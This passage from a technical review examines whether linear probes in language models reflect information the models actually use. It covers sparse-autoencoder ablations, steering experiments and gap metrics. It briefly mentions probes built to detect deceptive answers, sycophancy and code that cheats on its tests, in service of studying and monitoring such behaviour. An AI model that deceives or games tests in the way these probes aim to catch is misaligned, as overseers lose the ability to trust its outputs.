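| Spurious concept (true effect 0) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Causal concept (true effect 0.29) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

When κ is 0.7 or higher, the spurious concept appears to matter more than the causal one. AutoACER still gave the classifier a lower Delta Prob and higher average accuracy across the groups than ordinary training did. At κ = 0.99, Delta Prob stayed close to 0 even when the researchers set the spurious concept's effect to 1.

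They suggest that a theorem in the paper may explain this robustness. It applies to linear classifiers with separate causal and spurious features, and requires only that the estimated effects be in the right order by a sufficient margin. But the order in the table is wrong for most values of κ. The theorem also uses a simpler penalty, which shrinks the weights of concepts with small estimated effects.

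The penalty formula suggests another explanation, which the paper doesn't give. Let δ be the amount by which the concept raises the classifier's output. The difference f(x) − f(x′) is δ when x has the concept and −δ when it doesn't. If the two cases are equally common and the target effect has the same sign in both, the average penalty is R × (δ² + effect²). This is lowest when δ is 0, whatever the estimated effect is. If the training code follows the printed formula, AutoACER would teach the classifier to ignore every concept. That would explain its success with spurious concepts, but it would be a mistake for concepts the classifier should use.

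On the real tweets, AutoACER had about the same accuracy as ordinary training and the lowest Delta Prob of the methods tested. With a target effect of 0, its penalty is the average squared change in output, so training directly lowers a quantity very close to Delta Prob. Its low score on the real tweets shows that this training carries over to new tweets. The experiments focused on spurious concepts, so they provide little evidence that AutoACER can preserve the right amount of sensitivity to other concepts.

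Even a perfect estimate of a concept's effect on the labels would not always show how a classifier should behave. Suppose annotators rate the same remark as more toxic when its author uses African American English. Dialect then has a real causal effect on the labels. A method that matched this effect exactly would reproduce the annotators' bias, so someone still has to decide whether dialect should affect the classifier's answer.

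## Does the gap between decoding and use appear in large language models?

Most of the classifiers so far had a single task and their own head. A large language model has no separate head for contradictions or sentiment, so the prediction to test is the model's own answer, such as the word "True" or "False" after a statement. Researchers also rarely have a clean reference, because it is hard to retrain a model with billions of weights on text in which truth never varies. Nag and colleagues approximated a reference by changing the worked examples in the prompt. Researchers can't compute ψ without a reference, so they often change the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and check whether the answer changes.

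The gap does appear in large language models, but it often differs from the gap in head A, which doesn't use negation at all. In several of the studies below, the language model must be using the information somehow, because it answers correctly, but the direction a probe found has little effect on the answer.

### Deleting part of an activation

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each word or word piece, and each layer adds something to it. Single numbers in this list seldom correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

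h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Here h is the list of activations, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is how active that feature is. For any one input, nearly all the f_i are 0. Barez and colleagues list known failures of the dictionary, such as features that never activate, duplicates, and features that differ from one training run to the next.

Ablating a feature means subtracting f_i d_i from h and running the rest of the model on what remains. If the answer changes, something in that feature mattered for that input. These deletions can be much smaller than those in amnesic probing.

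### The features behind a truth probe

*Decodability is Not Causality* uses ablation to analyze a probe. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct received factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and similar topics, with an instruction to answer deceptively, and replied "True" or "False". The probe was a single direction at layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The paper also used an autoencoder with 16,384 features.

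The researchers ranked these features in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of w · d_i, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's weights w. The output ranking used the gradient, with respect to each f_i, of the model's margin (its total for "True" minus its total for "False"). The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, and the overall rank correlation was 0.10. They would largely agree if the answer depended mostly on the features that the probe weights heavily. The overlap is still about 20 times what chance would produce, so the rankings are related.

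Deleting 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The gap was narrower when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

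A deletion could also flip answers just by damaging the model. To rule this out, the researchers checked "coherence", the share of outputs that were still either "True" or "False", which stayed at 100%. But a model that answered "False" to everything would also score 100%. It is more reassuring that deleting 16 shared features flipped more answers than deleting the 16 features best aligned with the probe, even though the shared features made up less of the activations' length (5.7% versus 13.9%).

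The researchers also point out that most of the flips went one way. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". But the model had answered "True" 710 times before the deletion, so there were few "False" answers to flip. The deletion changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. The lean towards "False" is probably real, but much weaker than it looks from the raw counts.

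The share of answers that flipped peaked at 31% with 96 shared features deleted and fell to 10% with all 126 deleted. The lower-ranked features pushed the answer the opposite way, so deleting them partly canceled the effect of deleting the others. A low flip rate for a large set is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the features in it.

### A probe direction that did affect the answer

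Projecting out the truth probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, which is evidence that the model uses what the probe found, although the paper's title might suggest otherwise. The attempt to identify the important features from the probe's weights failed.

Ranking features by weight can mislead because a feature's contribution to the probe's output, f_i × (w · d_i), depends on its activity, f_i, as well as its weight, w · d_i. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.9 and an average activity of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and an average activity of 4. The first contributes 0.09 on average and the second 1.2, yet a ranking by weight puts the first higher.

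The researchers therefore also selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, without using the model's answers. Only 3 of these were among the 16 best-aligned features. The table compares the sets, with results averaged over five random seeds.

| Deleted features (16 in each set) | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
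| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The set that contributed most to the probe's output also flipped the most answers, almost as many as deleting the whole direction did. I think decoding and use largely coincide here, even though the study's main comparison, by weights, suggests a large gap between them.

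The choice of probe matters too. The researchers left out a logistic-regression probe because its most heavily weighted features depended on how strongly they penalized large weights. Its training accuracy was at least 98% at every setting, but the versions with no penalty and with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of their top 30 features. Klein found the same problem with equally accurate probes, so there may be no single set of features that the probe relies on.

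The main result comes from one model, one layer and one task, and it varies by topic. Deleting 16 shared features flipped 24% of the answers about Spanish–English translations and none of those about animal classes. The researchers also tried a probe in Qwen3-8B for code that cheats on its tests, but the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's output. Deleting features couldn't test the other 74%, which lay in the part of the activations that the autoencoder leaves out.

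### Tracing the probe's score and the next word

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) look for the same kind of separation within individual prompts in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They replace part of the model with sparse features that they can follow across layers, then build two maps for each prompt. One contains the features that raised a probe's score for a concept, and the other contains those that raised the score of the model's most likely next word. They then delete the features that appear only in the probe's map, only in the next word's map, or in both.

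The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. Each cell shows the probe's average score after the deletion and the share of prompts whose next word changed.

| Concept | Score before | Probe-only features deleted | Output-only features deleted | Shared features deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3, 0% | 101.8, 100% | 36.5, 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1, 0% | 28.7, 100% | 0.6, 30% |
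| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4, 0% | −20.9, 92% | −11.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8, 25% | 41.8, 100% | 2.9, 67% |

The separation looks almost perfect for toxicity and sentiment. Deleting the probe-only features greatly lowered the score without changing any next words, and deleting the output-only features did the reverse. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms to represent concepts and to produce words.

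That conclusion seems too strong. The model was continuing a text, not judging whether it was toxic, and many next words don't depend on toxicity. A model could choose one word without using toxicity but still use it when asked for a judgment. The method for selecting features also builds in part of the result. Each output-only set contains roughly 300 to 540 features chosen because they promote a particular word, and an effect is counted when that word disappears. The published tables don't compare these sets with the same number of random features.

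The shared features further weaken the separation between decoding and use. For truthfulness, deleting them removed 93% of the probe's score and changed 67% of the next words the model predicted. This fits the result for Gemma-2-9B, where a truth direction also affected the model's answers.

Some of the probe-only features may have little to do with the concept. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active for positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect that a text is a review. One of the main features for truthfulness responds to place names. If a probe's score depends partly on such features, deleting them can lower the score without removing any information the model has about sentiment or truth.

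Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, where deleting probe-only features never changed the next word. However, their truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, so there was little decoding of that concept to compare with its use.

### Pushing a model along the probe's direction

Deleting a direction shows whether a model needs the information it carries. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations to see whether this steers the answer. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, did this with six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using eight published training checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

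The tasks were simple contrasts with a designated answer, some with distracting cues or a misleading prior. For each saved copy, Xun trained a probe for the target variable, added the probe's direction at one layer, and measured the change in the margin between the designated answer and the strongest alternative. As a control, Xun used random directions of the same length.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 onwards in every model. The largest model's own answers were barely better than chance at step 1,000, with an AUROC of 0.52, and reached 0.91 only at the final step. Adding the probe's direction made no detectable difference in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and step. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 outside the normal range, so I would treat the five exceptions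 as weak evidence of an effect.

According to the paper's subtitle, representations "become readable before they become causal", but the experiment didn't capture either change. The probes were already near perfect at the first step tested, and the direction rarely gained a reliable effect afterwards. A probe that does this well on a model that can't yet do the task may be detecting something already obvious from the prompt's wording. Testing a probe on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the accuracy comes from the wording.

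At the final step, the largest model's answers followed the target variable fairly well, so the model must have been using information about it. The probe's direction still had no effect. The null result therefore applies only to that direction and doesn't show that the model ignores the variable.

The small effect might also reflect a weak test. The largest change in the margin was 0.016, which shifts a 50% answer probability by less than half a percentage point. Xun tried several strengths and the effect stayed flat, so it is less likely that the push was too weak. A useful check would be to find another direction that does change the answer when added at the same layer and strength. A repeat with two OLMo-2 models pointed the same way with smaller effects, and Xun rates it as weak support under rules set in advance.

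### Replacing France with Germany

Steering works much better in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, which reports both decoding accuracy and steering effect for four models and five domains. For a relation such as "Paris is part of France", the researchers estimate a direction for each possible parent. Accuracy is how often the direction closest to the representation of "Paris" belongs to the right parent. To measure the effect, they subtract the direction for France, add the one for Germany, and count a success if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France.

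Each cell of the table shows the accuracy followed by the success rate of the edits.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.14 | 0.92, 0.69 | 0.96, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.64 | 0.96, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.19 | 0.92, 0.46 | 0.98, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.35 |
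| Qwen3 14B | 0.76, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.12 | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.90, 0.46 | 0.80, 0.12 |

Outside research topics, the edits succeed more than half the time in the two Llama models, so most of the decoded directions there affect the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits along the estimated directions succeed 56% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random directions of the same size. In Qwen3 14B, accuracy for organisms is 0.80, but the edits succeed only 12% of the time.

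Across the 20 cells, accuracy (decoding) and success (use) have a correlation of about 0.62, but nearly all of it comes from the research topics column, where both are low. Without that column, the correlation is about 0.14.

The researchers kept only relations that each model could already answer correctly. Qwen3 14B could therefore place the organisms correctly. Its low success rate, like the null result for Pythia, means that the model uses this information to answer, but not mainly through the directions that decode it best.

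In Llama 3.1 8B, directions estimated from one domain often still decoded the right parent in another, but they steered the answer much less. Training Llama models further to be chat assistants had a similar but smaller effect, lowering decoding accuracy by 0.04 to 0.05 and the steering success rate by 0.07 to 0.10.

Methods that decoded better also steered better. On Llama 3.1 8B, simple averaging had a decoding accuracy of 0.40 and a steering success rate of 0.16, compared with 0.55 and 0.35 for a linear classifier and 0.75 and 0.56 for the researchers' own method. But the researchers chose their method's settings partly by how well it steered, which favors agreement between decoding and steering. The edits were also not very precise. They made 21% of correct answers wrong on items with a different parent, which they should have left alone.

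### When a probe and the model learn from the same examples

Even if a probe reveals little about what a model already uses, it might still predict what the model would learn from the same data. Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, tested this with passages in which two features always coincided. For example, every passage was either Spanish code or English prose, so κ was 1 and the labels didn't show which feature was intended. A linear probe on the model's averaged activations and a fine-tuned copy of the whole model both learned from such passages, then classified Spanish prose and English code, where the two features call for opposite answers.

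The experiments covered 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. Each kind of classifier was consistent enough that, with a single strength assigned to each feature, probes relied more on the stronger feature in 96.5% of pairs and fine-tuned models did so in 92.4%. But the rank correlation between the strengths for probes and those for fine-tuned models was only 0.63. Fine-tuned models relied more on marks such as a random string inserted once in a passage than the marks' effect on the activations would suggest.

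The probe's preference has a simple explanation. Suppose one feature moves the average activations by a vector a and the other by b, in opposite directions for its two values. The training classes then lie at a + b and −(a + b), and a simple linear probe points along a + b. For a test passage where the features disagree, at a − b, the probe's total is

(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

so the probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. If the lengths are 3 and 2, the total is 9 − 4 = 5 and the first feature wins. Fine-tuning changes the activations themselves, so this rule doesn't bind it. Naming the intended feature in the instructions usually moved the fine-tuned model towards that feature but barely affected the probe.

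Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features. If the lies in a probe's training data also differ from the true statements in, say, tone or language, the probe is therefore likely to learn that difference instead of lying. Language models wrote and labeled most of the passages, so the exact strengths may partly reflect how those models write.

### Subtracting the effect from the accuracy

Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, propose a single number for the distance between decoding and use, which they call the Representation–Intervention Gap:

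gap = accuracy of a probe − effect of an intervention

The probe's accuracy is rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, and the intervention's effect is normalized to run from 0 to 1. A large positive gap between the two is supposed to mean that a probe can decode the concept from the activations but that changing the concept has little effect.

Two quantities can both range from 0 to 1 without being on the same scale, as the three heads from earlier show. A negation probe is perfect for all three, so the first term of the gap is always 1. The table gives the gap at κ = 0.9 for three reasonable ways of measuring the effect.

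| Head | Reverse the negation feature, count changed answers | Delete the negation feature, count changed answers | Reverse the negation feature, compute Delta Prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: z_m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: z_m + 2 z_p | 0 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| C: z_m + 0.5 z_p | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

Head B's answer follows negation completely. Reversing the feature changes every answer, so the gap is 0. Deleting it leaves z_m, which gives the same answer in the majority groups, so only 10% of the answers change and the gap is 0.90. The head and the probe are the same in both cases. Again, only Delta Prob separates head C from head A.

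The gap after a deletion can also be well below 1 even when the model relies completely on the deleted direction. If a model answers "True" and "False" equally often and relies on one direction alone, deleting that direction leaves it with the same answer for every statement. Only half of its answers change, so the gap is 0.5. Xun divides the change in the answer's margin by the size of the activations along the probe's direction, and this ratio can also fall when the effect stays the same. In the largest Pythia model, those activations grew 57-fold during training, which would have shrunk the ratio 57-fold if the effect had not changed.

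Hsieh and Lian illustrate the gap with Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, but don't compute a value for the gap. They compare the activations that different languages produce in nine models, without training a probe. Yami's three nearest neighbors were always related Austronesian languages, but languages with less text also tended to be closer to Yami (distance from Yami correlated at 0.88 with the logarithm of corpus size).

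Their intervention fine-tuned the models for translation and, in one part of the network, updated only neurons that seemed specific to certain languages. In the cleanest comparison, this scored 0.29 points higher than updating the same number of random neurons on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The interval ran from −0.82 to 1.24, so there was no clear advantage. The comparison tests where new training helps, and doesn't show whether the models already use the similarity between languages when they translate.

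Hsieh and Lian suggest that interpretability researchers report the probe's accuracy and the intervention's effect as a pair. This is better than subtracting one from the other, provided that researchers also state what the intervention did and how large an effect a random change of the same size would have had.
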